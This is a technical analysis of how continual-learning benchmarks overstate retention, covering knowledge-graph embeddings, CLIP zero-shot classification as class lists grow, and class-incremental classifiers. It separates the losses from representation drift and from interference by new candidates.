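The remaining four methods also protect old knowledge. FMR rotates the parameter space to better judge which changes matter, then penalises changes. ETT-CKGE (Zhu et al.) learns a set of tokens that select the parts of the old vectors to align with the new ones. SAGE gives the vectors more dimensions as the graph grows. DebiasedKGE limits changes in both the length and the direction of the vectors.

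None of these methods directly addresses where a new entity's vector lies relative to the answer to an old query. Freezing an old vector keeps it in place, but a new vector can still end up beside it.

### Scores against all current entities

Pons and colleagues trained every method on top of TransE with 200-dimensional vectors. For the specialised methods, they used the settings the original papers recommend. After the last snapshot, they tested each model on the test facts of all snapshots. The table gives the results for ENTITY.

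| Method | MRR, past pool | MRR, current pool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint retraining | 0.237 | 0.211 | −11.0% |
| Finetuning | 0.163 | 0.143 | −12.3% |
| EMR | 0.169 | 0.148 | −12.4% |
| EWC | 0.228 | 0.185 | −18.9% |
| FMR | 0.230 | 0.187 | −18.7% |
| DebiasedKGE | 0.237 | 0.186 | −21.5% |
| SAGE | 0.249 | 0.193 | −22.5% |
| LKGE | 0.239 | 0.185 | −22.6% |
| ETT-CKGE | 0.259 | 0.200 | −22.8% |
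| FastKGE | 0.239 | 0.179 | −25.1% |
| incDE | 0.253 | 0.186 | −26.5% |

Pons and colleagues summarise the effect as an overestimate of up to 25%, but their percentages are falls from the old score. The overestimate is larger relative to the corrected score. If a score falls by a fraction d, the old score was too high by d / (1 − d). incDE's score fell by 26.5%, from 0.253 to 0.186, so its old score was 36% too high. FastKGE's old score was 34% too high and that of joint retraining was 12% too high.

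The correction removes most of the apparent progress since EWC, a general method from 2017. incDE leads EWC by 0.025 with the past pool but by only 0.001 with the current pool. FastKGE goes from 0.011 ahead of EWC to 0.006 behind. Liu et al. credit their distillation step with gains in MRR of 0.2% to 6.5%. Even if these are percentage points, the largest gain is 0.065, slightly less than the 0.067 that incDE loses here when new candidates are added to the pool.

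With newcomers included, incDE's Hits@1 on ENTITY falls from 0.150 to 0.109 and its Hits@10 from 0.446 to 0.335, a drop of about a quarter in each. Newcomers push the right answer out of the top ten for about one query in nine. In the earlier calculation, where every newcomer had the same tiny chance of outranking the answer, Hits@1 fell steeply and Hits@10 hardly changed. The similar drops here suggest that some answers are outranked by many newcomers and others by none.

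On ENTITY, five of the seven specialised methods beat joint retraining when scored against the past pool, and DebiasedKGE ties with it. None beats it against the current pool, where the best of them, ETT-CKGE, is 0.011 behind. Pons and colleagues conclude that training on all the data at once gives vectors that resist interference better. A likely reason is that retraining compares old answers directly with new ones.

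This conclusion is well supported for the graphs that gain many new entities, but not for all eight graphs. On FACT, where the choice of candidate pool has little effect on scores, five of the seven specialised methods still beat retraining after the correction. The best of them, SAGE, scores 0.215, against 0.204 for retraining. On PS-CKGE, incDE scores 0.219 and retraining 0.214. On RELATION, retraining scores 0.220 and the best specialised method 0.198, whichever pool the tester uses.

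The strength of the retraining baseline is also uncertain. Qi and colleagues report 0.264 for retraining on ENTITY, also with TransE and 200 dimensions. Their score on the past pool must be at least that high, whichever pool they used, because removing newcomers can't lower it. None of the seven specialised methods in the table reaches 0.264, so with a retrained model this good, the old test would not have shown continual methods beating retraining. The falls caused by newcomers don't depend on this baseline, since each is the difference between two scores of the same model.

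### Splitting the loss on the first snapshot

The test facts of the first snapshot go through the most updates and meet the most newcomers. Pons and colleagues therefore used them to measure how much of the loss comes from drift and how much from interference. They needed three scores, which in the notation for M, with the snapshots numbered from 1 to 5, are

- M(1, 1, past), the score right after learning the first snapshot,
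- M(5, 1, past), the score of the final model against the first snapshot's entities,
- M(5, 1, current), the score of the final model against all entities.

The first two scores differ only in the model, so M(1, 1, past) − M(5, 1, past) is the loss from drift. The last two differ only in the pool, so M(5, 1, past) − M(5, 1, current) is the loss from interference. The two add up to the total loss, M(1, 1, past) − M(5, 1, current).

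| Dataset and method | M(1, 1, past) | M(5, 1, past) | M(5, 1, current) | Loss from drift | Loss from interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY, finetuning | 0.303 | 0.180 | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.050 |
| ENTITY, EWC | 0.303 | 0.304 | 0.192 | −0.001 | 0.112 |
| ENTITY, incDE | 0.338 | 0.308 | 0.162 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| ENTITY, FastKGE | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.179 | 0.000 | 0.153 |
| GraphHigher, LKGE | 0.394 | 0.403 | 0.194 | −0.009 | 0.209 |
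| GraphHigher, FastKGE | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.185 | 0.000 | 0.248 |
| RELATION, finetuning | 0.259 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| RELATION, FastKGE | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.276 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

FastKGE shows the effect of new competitors most clearly because its old vectors are frozen. On ENTITY, its score against the old entities is exactly the same after four more snapshots, so the usual test shows no forgetting. Against all current entities, its MRR on the first snapshot has fallen by 46%. On GraphHigher it has fallen by 57%, after the number of competitors grew from 900 to 14,541.

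EWC isn't frozen, but its result on ENTITY is nearly the same. Its past-pool score rises slightly, from 0.303 to 0.304, while its current-pool score falls by more than a third. LKGE on GraphHigher improves by 0.009 on the past pool and loses about half its score on the current one. Training on later facts did improve the ranking among the old entities, but someone who queries the finished graph gets answers from the current pool.

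The pattern is reversed on RELATION, where finetuning lowers the score on the first snapshot by 73% and adding the new candidates lowers it no further. Protecting the old vectors is the right remedy here. Cui and colleagues also found that this protection helps, since removing LKGE's penalty on moving old vectors lowered its overall MRR on RELATION from 0.192 to 0.040.

FastKGE keeps almost its whole first-snapshot score on RELATION, but that score measures only what the model has kept. Over all five snapshots, FastKGE reaches only 0.169, compared with 0.198 for incDE and 0.220 for joint retraining, because its frozen vectors can't be updated with the many new facts about old entities.

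### Why the order of subtraction matters

The sizes of the two losses depend on which one the tester counts first. Suppose France starts as the top answer for Paris. Training then moves Germany above France, and Italy joins the pool and also scores above France. France now ranks third, so its reciprocal rank has fallen from 1 to 1/3.

If drift is counted first, Germany moves France from rank 1 to rank 2, a loss of 0.5 in reciprocal rank, and Italy then moves it from 2 to 3, a loss of 0.17. If interference is counted first, Italy accounts for the loss of 0.5 and Germany for the loss of 0.17. The total is 0.67 either way, and Germany and Italy each push France down one place, but whichever is counted first is assigned three quarters of the loss.

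Pons and colleagues always count the loss from drift before the loss from interference. An item that has already lost its place to an old entity can lose less when new entities are added, so measured interference tends to be small for methods that allow a lot of drift. This partly explains why the loss from interference on ENTITY is only 0.050 for finetuning, against 0.153 for FastKGE. The difference doesn't mean that finetuning handles new entities three times as well.

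Dividing the loss from interference by the score that remained after drift makes the comparison fairer. New competitors remove 28% of the remaining score for finetuning, 37% for EWC and 46% for FastKGE. The ranking of the methods is the same, but the differences are smaller. These percentages still aren't fully comparable, because the items that a finetuned model still scores well on after drift may be the easy ones, whose answers score far above any competitor.

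A tester can't simply run the calculation in the opposite order, because that would combine the old vectors as they were after the first snapshot with the newcomers' vectors as they were at the end. The model never trained these two sets together, and if drift has moved the old vectors and the relations, the two sets' positions no longer fit each other. This problem doesn't arise for FastKGE, because nothing drifted and interference accounts for the whole loss in either order.

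### Other ways of scoring triples

TransE is only one way of scoring a triple. Pons and colleagues also compared ten scoring models on ENTITY. They used finetuning for all ten because most specialised methods work only with TransE. For each model, they searched for the best vector size and learning rate on the first snapshot, then tried three learning rates for the later ones.

TransR, like TransE, adds the relation vector to the head vector, but first maps the entities into a separate space for each relation. RotatE represents a relation as a rotation that turns the head vector toward the tail vector. ComplEx uses vectors of complex numbers and scores a fact by multiplying its head, relation and tail vectors, with a higher score meaning a more plausible fact.

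The table shows the split for the first snapshot, with TransE for comparison. The last two columns give the average score on a new snapshot right after learning it and the final MRR over all snapshots with the current pool.

| Scoring model | First snapshot, after learning it | At the end, past pool | At the end, current pool | New snapshots, after learning them | Final MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
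| TransR | 0.295 | 0.273 | 0.270 | 0.183 | 0.188 |
| TransE | 0.339 | 0.293 | 0.215 | 0.298 | 0.226 |
| RotatE | 0.407 | 0.344 | 0.223 | 0.442 | 0.295 |
| ComplEx | 0.354 | 0.081 | 0.058 | 0.378 | 0.112 |

TransR forgets almost nothing and loses only 0.003 to newcomers, but it also learns the new snapshots worst. The two may be connected, because newcomers with poorly trained vectors are less likely to outrank older entities. RotatE loses 0.121 to newcomers, about 40 times as much as TransR, yet has the highest final MRR of the ten models. Ranking the models by how little they forget would therefore give a very different order from ranking them by final MRR.

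ComplEx loses 0.273 of its 0.354 score to drift. Its loss from interference, 0.023, looks small next to RotatE's, but this is another effect of counting drift first. New competitors remove 28% of the score ComplEx has left after drift, compared with 35% for RotatE.

Pons and colleagues conclude that models that translate or rotate vectors are more stable than models that multiply them. This holds on average, but there are exceptions. TorusE, which they class with TransE, loses 82% in total, compared with 67% for DistMult, a multiplying model. TorusE's score falls from 0.398 to 0.176 through drift and then to 0.072 through newcomers.

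The experiment also shows that the losses from drift and interference depend on tuning. In the main comparison, finetuned TransE's score on the first snapshot of ENTITY fell from 0.303 to 0.180 through drift, then to 0.130 through interference from new competitors. With the tuned settings, it falls from 0.339 to 0.293 and then to 0.215. The loss from drift shrinks from 0.123 to 0.046, while the loss from interference grows from 0.050 to 0.078 because more of the score remains after drift.

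The tuned model's final MRR on the current pool is 0.226, higher than joint retraining (0.211) and every specialised method in the main comparison. The comparison is uneven because the specialised methods ran with the settings from their original papers and might also improve if tuned on this graph. We won't know how much they gain over careful finetuning on a graph like ENTITY until someone tunes all the methods equally and tests them on the current pool.

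## Image-text models: accuracy lost without any change to the model

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, can take on a new class without training. The user only adds the class name to a list. Frozen graph embeddings come close, but each new entity still needs a trained vector. Because CLIP itself doesn't change, any accuracy it loses on old images comes from the new names.

CLIP has two neural networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images with captions, pulling each image's vector toward the vector of its own caption and pushing it away from the vectors of other images' captions. To classify a photograph, the user writes each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a bee", computes the vector of each phrase and picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the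 image's vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Suppose a photograph of a bee has a similarity of 0.260 to "bee" and 0.255 to "beetle", so CLIP classifies it correctly. If the user then adds "spider", which has a similarity of 0.262, CLIP answers "spider", although the other two similarities haven't changed. The score against the past pool, M(t, i, past), therefore stays constant as the list grows, and the entire loss is interference. Like TransE, CLIP scores each candidate separately, so a longer list can't raise its accuracy on the same images. CLIP didn't learn these classes in steps, so an "old" class here is one whose name was on the list earlier.

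### CIFAR-100 in groups of five

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, measured this loss by computing three scores on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 standard groups of five. The group Insects, for example, contains bee, beetle, butterfly, caterpillar and cockroach.

- Within-group accuracy (Acc-C in the paper) tests each group separately, with only its own five names on the list, and averages over the groups.
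- Expansion accuracy (Acc-E) starts with one group and adds the others one at a time, with both their names and their images. It averages the accuracy over all 20 stages and over 2,000 random orders.
- Fixed-image accuracy (Acc-S) keeps the images of one group and adds only the names of the other 19 groups. It averages over the 19 stages, over 100 random orders and over all 20 choices of the fixed group.

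The table shows results for three versions of CLIP with different image networks. RN101 is a convolutional network, and the other two are transformers that cut the image into patches 32 or 16 pixels wide.

| Version of CLIP | Within-group accuracy | Expansion accuracy | Fixed-image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN101 | 68.3% | 55.4% | 54.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.0% | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.7% | 72.6% | 72.0% |

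Expansion accuracy and fixed-image accuracy are nearly the same because the fall in accuracy comes entirely from the added names, not the new images. For example, when the list holds six groups in random order, the model must choose for an average image among the names of its own group and five random others, whether or not the test also includes the other groups' images. Expansion accuracy differs only in including the first stage, when the list holds a single group, so it should equal one twentieth of the within-group accuracy plus nineteen twentieths of the fixed-image accuracy. For RN101 that gives 55.6%, and the measured value is 55.4%.

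Both averages understate the loss of accuracy with the full list of names. Accuracy on a fixed set of images can only fall as names are added, so the average over lists of 10, 15, 20 and so on up to 100 names is higher than the accuracy with all 100. If accuracy fell in equal steps from 80% with five names to 60% with 100, the expansion accuracy would be about 70%, and the loss would look about half as large as it is.

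For the five insect classes, Ren, Li and colleagues report that ViT-B/32 recognises 81.2% of images when it chooses among those five names and 57.0% when it chooses among all 100, so it loses about three in ten of the images it had right. *Decomposing and Composing* (Fa, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that ViT-B/16 scores 68.2% on the whole of CIFAR-100 with all 100 names. That is 11.5 points below the within-group accuracy of 79.7%, whereas the loss estimated from the fixed-image average is 7.7 points. The comparison is rough because the two papers may have used different phrases around the class names, which can shift CLIP's accuracy by several points.

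These are results for models from 2021 and 2022. The design still has the advantage that it changes only the list.

### Similar names and small margins

Every group in CIFAR-100 ends up with 95 rivals, but the groups lose very different amounts of accuracy. With ViT-B/32, the average loss is 0.53 points for Flowers and 21.08 points for medium-sized mammals. The flowers are orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips, and few of the other 95 names resemble them. The mammals are fox, porcupine, possum, raccoon and skunk, and their rivals include wolf, squirrel, rabbit and shrew. The Flowers images are like the safe items in the earlier calculation of accuracy against the number of classes, which stay correct however many rivals are added.

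Ren, Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined whole datasets. Flower species, pet breeds and car models are unrelated, and putting all their names on one list lowered the fixed-image accuracy by at most 0.1 points for each of the seven models they tested. Combining CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which all contain everyday objects and animals, lowered it by 25 to 34 points. Part of that loss comes from overlapping labels. The researchers removed duplicate names, but "cat" from CIFAR-10 and "tiger cat" from ImageNet both stayed on the list, and a model that calls a striped cat a tiger cat may well be right.

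Expansion accuracy fell by 2.5 to 9.0 points on the flowers, pets and cars, even though the added names did no harm. This is probably because expansion accuracy pools the images of all three datasets, so a large dataset with low accuracy lowers the result. Fixed-image accuracy is therefore the better measure of interference when groups differ in size.

A few well-chosen names can lower accuracy more than dozens of ordinary ones. Ren, Li and colleagues searched the nouns in WordNet, a large lexical database, for the three that would most reduce CLIP's accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" lowered it by 52.7 points. Equidae is the horse family, and CIFAR-10 contains horses and automobiles. "Bitmap" may lower accuracy because the images are only 32 pixels wide, so the word describes all of them fairly well.

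They explain CLIP's sensitivity by its small margins. An image's margin is its similarity to the right name minus its similarity to the closest wrong name. In a sample of 15 CIFAR-100 classes, similarity averaged 0.20 over all image-name pairs and only 0.26 over the correct pairs. The median margin was 0.005. For a typical image, a new name therefore needs to be only slightly closer than the closest existing wrong name to become the top prediction.

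Ren, Li and colleagues attribute the small margins to the name vectors being too close together. CLIP's training compares images with captions, but not captions with each other, so nothing directly pushes the vectors of different names apart. SLIP and DeCLIP, two later models whose training also compares images with images or texts with texts, spread their name vectors much more evenly.

The comparison between models supports this only in part. DeCLIP lost 8.3 points of fixed-image accuracy, slightly less than the 9.1 lost by the CLIP version with the same image network. SLIP lost 13.5 points, against 7.7 for its CLIP counterpart, though it also had less training data. Ren, Li and colleagues also mixed captions of similar images into CLIP's class descriptions, which doubled the median margin to 0.01 but reduced ViT-B/32's accuracy loss only from 9.1 to 7.9 points.

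### Lists of a thousand names

The older test for continual learning with CLIP tells the model which dataset an image comes from, so the model chooses only among that dataset's class names. *Advancing Cross-domain Discriminability in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced a test without this hint, in which the model chooses among the class names of ten datasets at once. According to *LADA* (2025), there are 1,100 classes in total. The table shows the accuracy of unmodified CLIP on both tests.

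| Dataset | Own names only | Names of all ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 54.9% | 36.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 59.6% | 46.7% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| Flowers | 71.0% | 63.6% |
| DTD (textures) | 44.6% | 37.3% |
| Food | 88.5% | 84.0% |
| OxfordPet | 89.0% | 86.7% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 65.2% | 63.7% |
| Aircraft | 24.3% | 23.5% |
| StanfordCars | 64.7% | 66.1% |

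Accuracy on StanfordCars rises by 1.4 points. A longer list can't cause that by itself, so something else must differ between the two tests, perhaps the phrases around the names. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, but the largest drops are much larger than that. EuroSAT probably loses accuracy because its classes are types of land and SUN397 adds hundreds of place names to the list. Aircraft loses almost nothing because CLIP mostly confuses one aircraft model with another, and those names were on the list from the start.

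Fa and colleagues ran a similar test with CIFAR-100 as an eleventh dataset. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) counts 1,201 classes across the eleven. Comparing two of Fa and colleagues' tables, CLIP's average accuracy is 65.3% when it is given the image's dataset and 56.8% when it isn't. Accuracy falls from 68.2% to 37.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 88.4% to 58.6% on Caltech101, but barely changes on the cars, pets, food and aircraft datasets. The 58.6% on Caltech101 is 18 points lower than in the ten-dataset test. CIFAR-100 and Caltech101 both contain everyday objects and animals, so some of these errors may again be correct answers that use the other dataset's name for the same thing.

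This kind of test has become standard for continual learning with CLIP. *COMET* (Woo, Park and Kim, 2026) uses it with a list of all classes the model has trained on so far plus those it hasn't seen yet. The list therefore has the same length at every step and is larger than the current pool. Rival names already lower the score at the first step, so a measure of change such as backward transfer doesn't capture their effect. Detecting it requires comparing the score with one from a shorter list.

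*PhaseCLIP* (2026) shows the decline in stages on a collection of aerial and satellite images. Unmodified CLIP scores 46.1% with 20 classes, 36.3% with 40, 34.3% with 60, 31.4% with 80 and 28.8% with all 113. As in expansion accuracy, each stage adds test images as well as class names. The classes are added in only one order, so some of the decline may come from later classes being harder in themselves.

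### Classes stored as image vectors

A class can be added without training even if it has no name. *LVP-CLIP* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2025) represents each class by the average vector of its training images, computed with an unmodified CLIP model (ViT-L/14), and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest vector. This gave 80.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.3% using class names. Adding a class means storing another 768 numbers and leaves the old vectors unchanged, so this method also has no representation drift.

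Ma and colleagues then combined four datasets: CIFAR-100, a 100-class part of ImageNet, DomainNet (345 classes of drawings, paintings and photographs) and CORe50 (50 objects). The weighted average accuracy was 82.7% when each dataset was tested separately, and accuracy was 80.9% when the model chose among all 595 classes. They attribute the loss of 1.8 points mainly to crowding, since nothing stored had changed.

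This loss of 1.8 points is much smaller than the 8.5 that CLIP lost with the class names from eleven datasets. One possible reason is that an average of images also captures how a dataset looks. The small, blurry images of CIFAR-100 have blurry averages, which may keep them apart from sharp photographs of the same objects, whereas the name "butterfly" is the same for both. If so, the image vectors restore some of the information about which dataset an image comes from. The 1.8 points also cover only part of the interference. Each dataset's separate score already came from a choice among 50 to 345 classes, so the figure includes competition from other datasets' classes but not from the classes that each dataset added as it grew.

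A classifier trained on all the data at once, with the same CLIP features, also lost 1.8 points when Ma and colleagues combined the datasets, from 88.9% to 87.1%. L2P and DualPrompt, which do keep training, lost 43.7 and 42.6 points. Ma and colleagues attribute most of that loss to forgetting. This is plausible because the results with stored vectors show that 595 classes can share the space with little loss of accuracy, but nobody checked by scoring the trained L2P and DualPrompt models on the shorter lists.

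### The number of rivals and their similarity

CLIP can also search for images that match a text, in which case the images are the growing pool. *ILIAS* (Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) is a test with 1,000 specific objects, such as a particular statue or toy, hidden among 100 million photographs. The photographs were all on Flickr by 2014 and the objects all appeared later, so none of the added photographs can be an unrecorded correct answer. Unrecorded correct answers are a problem for both knowledge graphs and lists of overlapping class names.

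The score, mAP@1k, is higher when the right images appear nearer the top of the first thousand results. SigLIP 2, a newer model than CLIP, searched for the objects using written descriptions. It scored 24.7 among 5 million photographs and 19.8 among all 100 million, a loss of about a fifth with no change to the model.

Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues picked the 5 million photographs because they looked most like the kinds of objects in the test. To see how much this selection mattered, they used an earlier model, SigLIP, with one extra trained layer, and searched with a picture of the object instead of a description.

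| Photographs competing with the right ones | SigLIP's mAP@1k |
|---|---|
| 5 million chosen at random | 41.8 |
| 5 million chosen for similarity | 34.3 |
| All 100 million | 28.9 |

Replacing random photographs with similar ones lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, more than the 5.4 points lost by adding the remaining 95 million photographs. About 26 million random photographs made the search as hard as the 5 million similar ones did. The models' ranking also changed as the pool grew. DINOv2, which learns from images alone, ranked last of five models with no other photographs in the pool but was ahead of two of them at 100 million.

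Yan (2026), in *Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps*, isolated the effect of similarity by adding one name at a time to the list of candidate classes. The models in this study label every pixel of an image with a class name. Yan measured them by IoU, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area they cover together. Adding one name similar to an existing class lowered that class's IoU by about 8.5 points, and the loss grew with the similarity of the two names. Adding unrelated names had no effect. Most of Yan's paper concerns damage caused by training, but this experiment changed only the list, and the loss also occurred in a model whose image features and scoring had never been trained further.

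Similarity between names doesn't predict every loss, however. When Yan generated harmful three-word phrases by automatic search, 12 of 150 searches produced phrases that took pixels from a class without closely resembling its name. One of them caused a loss of 31.7 points. "Bitmap" was similar in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, since it resembles the images more than it resembles any class name. The loss ultimately depends on how close the new name is to the old images, and its similarity to the old name is only a guide to that.

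Some newer image-text models don't score each name separately, so their accuracy can rise when the list grows. *The Cost of Omission* (2026) tested object detectors that process all the requested names together before searching an image. When the request had only 8 names, adding more raised the accuracy of one detector, GD-L, by 12.45 points on AP50, which counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The gain was 8.58 points with 16 names and 2.42 with 40. When the request already contained all 80 names in the test, extra names lowered the score by 2.82 points. The detector evidently uses the other names as context, and a short list provides too little. CLIP doesn't benefit in this way because each name's vector is the same on any list.

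## Trained classifiers: being told the task versus choosing among all classes

Unlike CLIP, an ordinary classifier has to train on images of a new class, so adding a class changes both the candidate answers for an old image and the network that classifies it. On Split MNIST, the same method can score 99% when the network is told which task an image belongs to and 20% when it has to choose among all ten digits.

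### One set of outputs, two scores

A tester who knows an image's task can mask the outputs of all the other tasks, which restricts the choice to the task pool. Without masking, the choice is among all outputs, which make up the current pool. The raw scores are the same either way, so one pass through the network is enough for both tests.

Suppose a network has finished all five steps of Split MNIST and produces these made-up scores for an image of a 1.

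| Digit | Raw score | Probability with the task label | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 3% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 20% |
| 2 to 7 | 0 each | masked | 3% each |
| 8 | 1 | masked | 7% |
| 9 | 3 | masked | 54% |

The network correctly answers 1 when given the task label, but answers 9 when it must choose among all classes. It still separates 0 from 1 well, but the output for 9, which comes from the last task, has a higher score than either.

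### Picking the task, then the class

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the probability of a class into two factors:

P(class) = P(task) × P(class, given the task).

In the example, the outputs for 0 and 1 together hold 22.6% of the probability, and the output for 1 holds 88.1% of that share. The product is 0.226 × 0.881 = 0.199, which rounds to the 20% in the table.

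Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the right class. The logarithm turns the product of the task probability and the within-task probability into a sum, so the loss on the image is 1.49 for the task plus 0.13 for the class within the task. The choice of task accounts for more than 90% of the loss.

Accuracy splits in a similar way. If the highest of all the scores belongs to a class from the right task, that class is also the highest within its task, and masking wouldn't change the answer. An unmasked answer is therefore right exactly when the top class lies in the right task and the masked answer is also right. This gives

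accuracy over all classes = share of items with the right task × share of those items with the right class.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 test images, the masked answer is right for 900, the top class is in the right task for 500, and both are true for 480. The accuracy over all classes is 0.5 × 0.96 = 48%, where 0.96 is the masked accuracy on the 500 images whose top class is in the right task. Multiplying 0.5 by the masked accuracy on all the images, 0.9, would give only 45%, which is too low because images whose task is easy to identify are usually easy to classify within that task too.

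Most papers report the masked and unmasked accuracies but not how often the network picked the right task. That share is at least the unmasked accuracy, and at most the unmasked accuracy plus the share of images whose masked answer is wrong. The last column of the next table applies this rule to results from Kim and colleagues.

HAT locks the weights that matter for earlier tasks. CSI trains the network to recognise images that don't belong to the current task, using rotated copies of the task's own images as examples of ones that don't belong.

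| Method | Dataset | With the task label | Without it | Right task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 96.7% | 62.7% | 62.7% to 66.0% |
| HAT with CSI | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 98.7% | 87.8% | 87.8% to 89.1% |
| HAT | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 84.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% to 57.1% |
| HAT with CSI | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 92.0% | 63.3% | 63.3% to 71.3% |

HAT forgets almost nothing when the tester supplies the task label, but without it HAT assigns more than a third of CIFAR-10 images to the wrong task. Adding CSI raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2 points with the task label and by 25 points without it. Nearly all of the 25-point gain must come from picking the right task more often, since the share of images assigned to the right task rose by at least 21.8 points.

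Kim and colleagues conclude that a good classifier over all classes needs both factors. They also prove that a small loss on picking the task guarantees a small loss on detecting outsiders, and vice versa. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, agree that picking the task is the difficult part but consider an ordinary outsider detector wasteful because it ignores available information. By test time, the system has learned the other tasks and may have stored some of their images, and their method uses both to pick the task.

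### The Split MNIST comparison

Van de Ven and Tolias compared many training methods on Split MNIST in *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), and van de Ven and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022. Both studies averaged their results over 20 runs of a small network. Two of the methods, finetuning and EWC, also appeared in the knowledge-graph tests. A third, generative replay, trains a second network to produce images resembling the earlier digits, and trains the classifier on these together with images of the new digits.

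| Method | 2019, with the label | 2019, without | 2022, with the label | 2022, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 87.19% | 19.90% | 84.32% | 19.89% |
| EWC | 98.64% | 20.01% | 99.06% | 20.64% |
| Generative replay | 99.50% | 90.79% | 99.50% | 90.35% |
| Joint retraining | 99.66% | 97.94% | 99.67% | 98.17% |

With the task label, EWC is within about a percentage point of joint retraining. Without it, EWC is hardly better than no protection. The 20% accuracy without the label is what a network averages if it recognises 8 and 9 perfectly but assigns every older digit to one of those two classes, because it then gets 100% on the last task and 0% on the other four.

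The gap between the columns overstates the effect of the mask, because the networks were trained separately for each setting. In task-incremental training, only the current task's outputs are active, so an image of an 8 has no direct effect on the output weights for 0 to 7. In class-incremental training, the old outputs are also active, and every image of an 8 or a 9 pushes their scores down. Removing the mask from the 99% network would probably not reduce its accuracy to 20%. In Kim and colleagues' tests on Split MNIST, HAT, which trains each task's outputs separately, scored 99.9% with the task label and 81.9% without it.

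Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *Class-incremental learning: survey and performance evaluation on image classification* that a model finetuned without stored images forgets much less if the training loss covers only the current task's classes. They scored the model on all classes seen so far, so the improvement doesn't come from an easier test.

Part of the gap between the settings also exists because choosing among all classes is harder than choosing among the classes of a known task. Van de Ven and colleagues ran the same comparison on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes.

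| Method | With the label | Without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 61.43% | 7.71% | 53.7 |
| EWC | 76.34% | 8.24% | 68.1 |
| Generative replay | 71.40% | 9.67% | 61.7 |
| Replay of 100 stored images per class | 76.43% | 37.57% | 38.9 |
| Joint retraining | 78.78% | 49.78% | 29.0 |

Joint retraining has no old tasks to forget, so its 29-point drop is roughly the accuracy lost by choosing among 100 classes instead of ten. EWC loses 39 points more than that. Finetuning ends at 7.71% over all 100 classes, which would be 77% on the last ten if it got everything else wrong. That is close to the 78.78% that joint retraining reaches with the task label, so the network has probably learned its latest task about as well as it could and predicts a class from that task for almost every input.

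Generative replay worked very well on digits, but here its accuracy also falls to about what a model would get by knowing only one task. Van de Ven and colleagues conclude that replaying generated images is not a good approach when the images are complex. Replaying real stored images gave 37.57% accuracy.

### Classes that never met in training

Masana and colleagues identify two causes of forgetting that appear only when the tester withholds the task label. The first is inter-task confusion. A network learns features that separate the classes it sees together. Suppose it first learns to tell cats from dogs, then cows from horses. Body size would separate a cat from a cow, but neither task requires it, so the network may never learn to use it. Freezing every weight after each task wouldn't help, because the network was never trained to tell cats from cows.

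Van de Ven and colleagues explain that EWC fails because preserving what the network learned about 0 and 1 while it learns 2 and 3 doesn't teach it to separate 1 from 2. Italy outranked France in the knowledge-graph example for the same reason. They suggest a network may need either replay, which brings the old and new classes together during training, or a stored template for each class, which allows the comparison at test time.

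### Inflated scores for the newest classes

The second cause is recency bias. At the end of training, the network has just seen many images of the newest classes and few or none of the older ones, so it tends to give the newest classes higher scores whatever the image. In the made-up example, 9 gets the highest score, 3. Masana and colleagues show that, in a network trained with a store of old images, the final layer's weights and added constants are larger for recent classes than for old ones.

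*Large Scale Incremental Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the final layer was responsible for the lost accuracy. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five steps of 20 classes, with a store of 2,000 old images. At the last step, the store held about 25 images for each of the 80 old classes, while each new class had 500. The finished network reached 40.34% accuracy over all 100 classes. Wu and colleagues then froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer on all the images, old and new, which raised accuracy to 60.93%. The features hadn't changed, so at least 20 points of the loss came from how the final layer used them.

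Retraining on all the data defeats the purpose of continual learning, so they looked for a cheaper repair. Their method, BiC (for bias correction), leaves the raw scores of the old classes alone and changes the score o of every new class to

αo + β.

All the new classes share the same α and β. Wu and colleagues keep out of the main training a tenth of the stored old images and a matching number of new ones. They then freeze the network and choose α and β to minimise the loss on this balanced set. The set has to be separate because a network tends to overfit the few old images it trains on, which would make the old classes look better recognised than they are.

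In the example of the 1, the newest classes are 8 and 9. With α = 0.8 and β = −1, the score for 9 falls from 3 to 1.4 and the score for 8 falls from 1 to −0.2. The score for 1 stays at 2, which is now the highest.

The correction affects only the choice of task. With a positive α, it changes the new classes' scores but not their order, so the masked answer stays the same. For this reason, Kim and colleagues, who rescaled each task's scores in a similar way, left the rescaled versions out of their task-label comparison.

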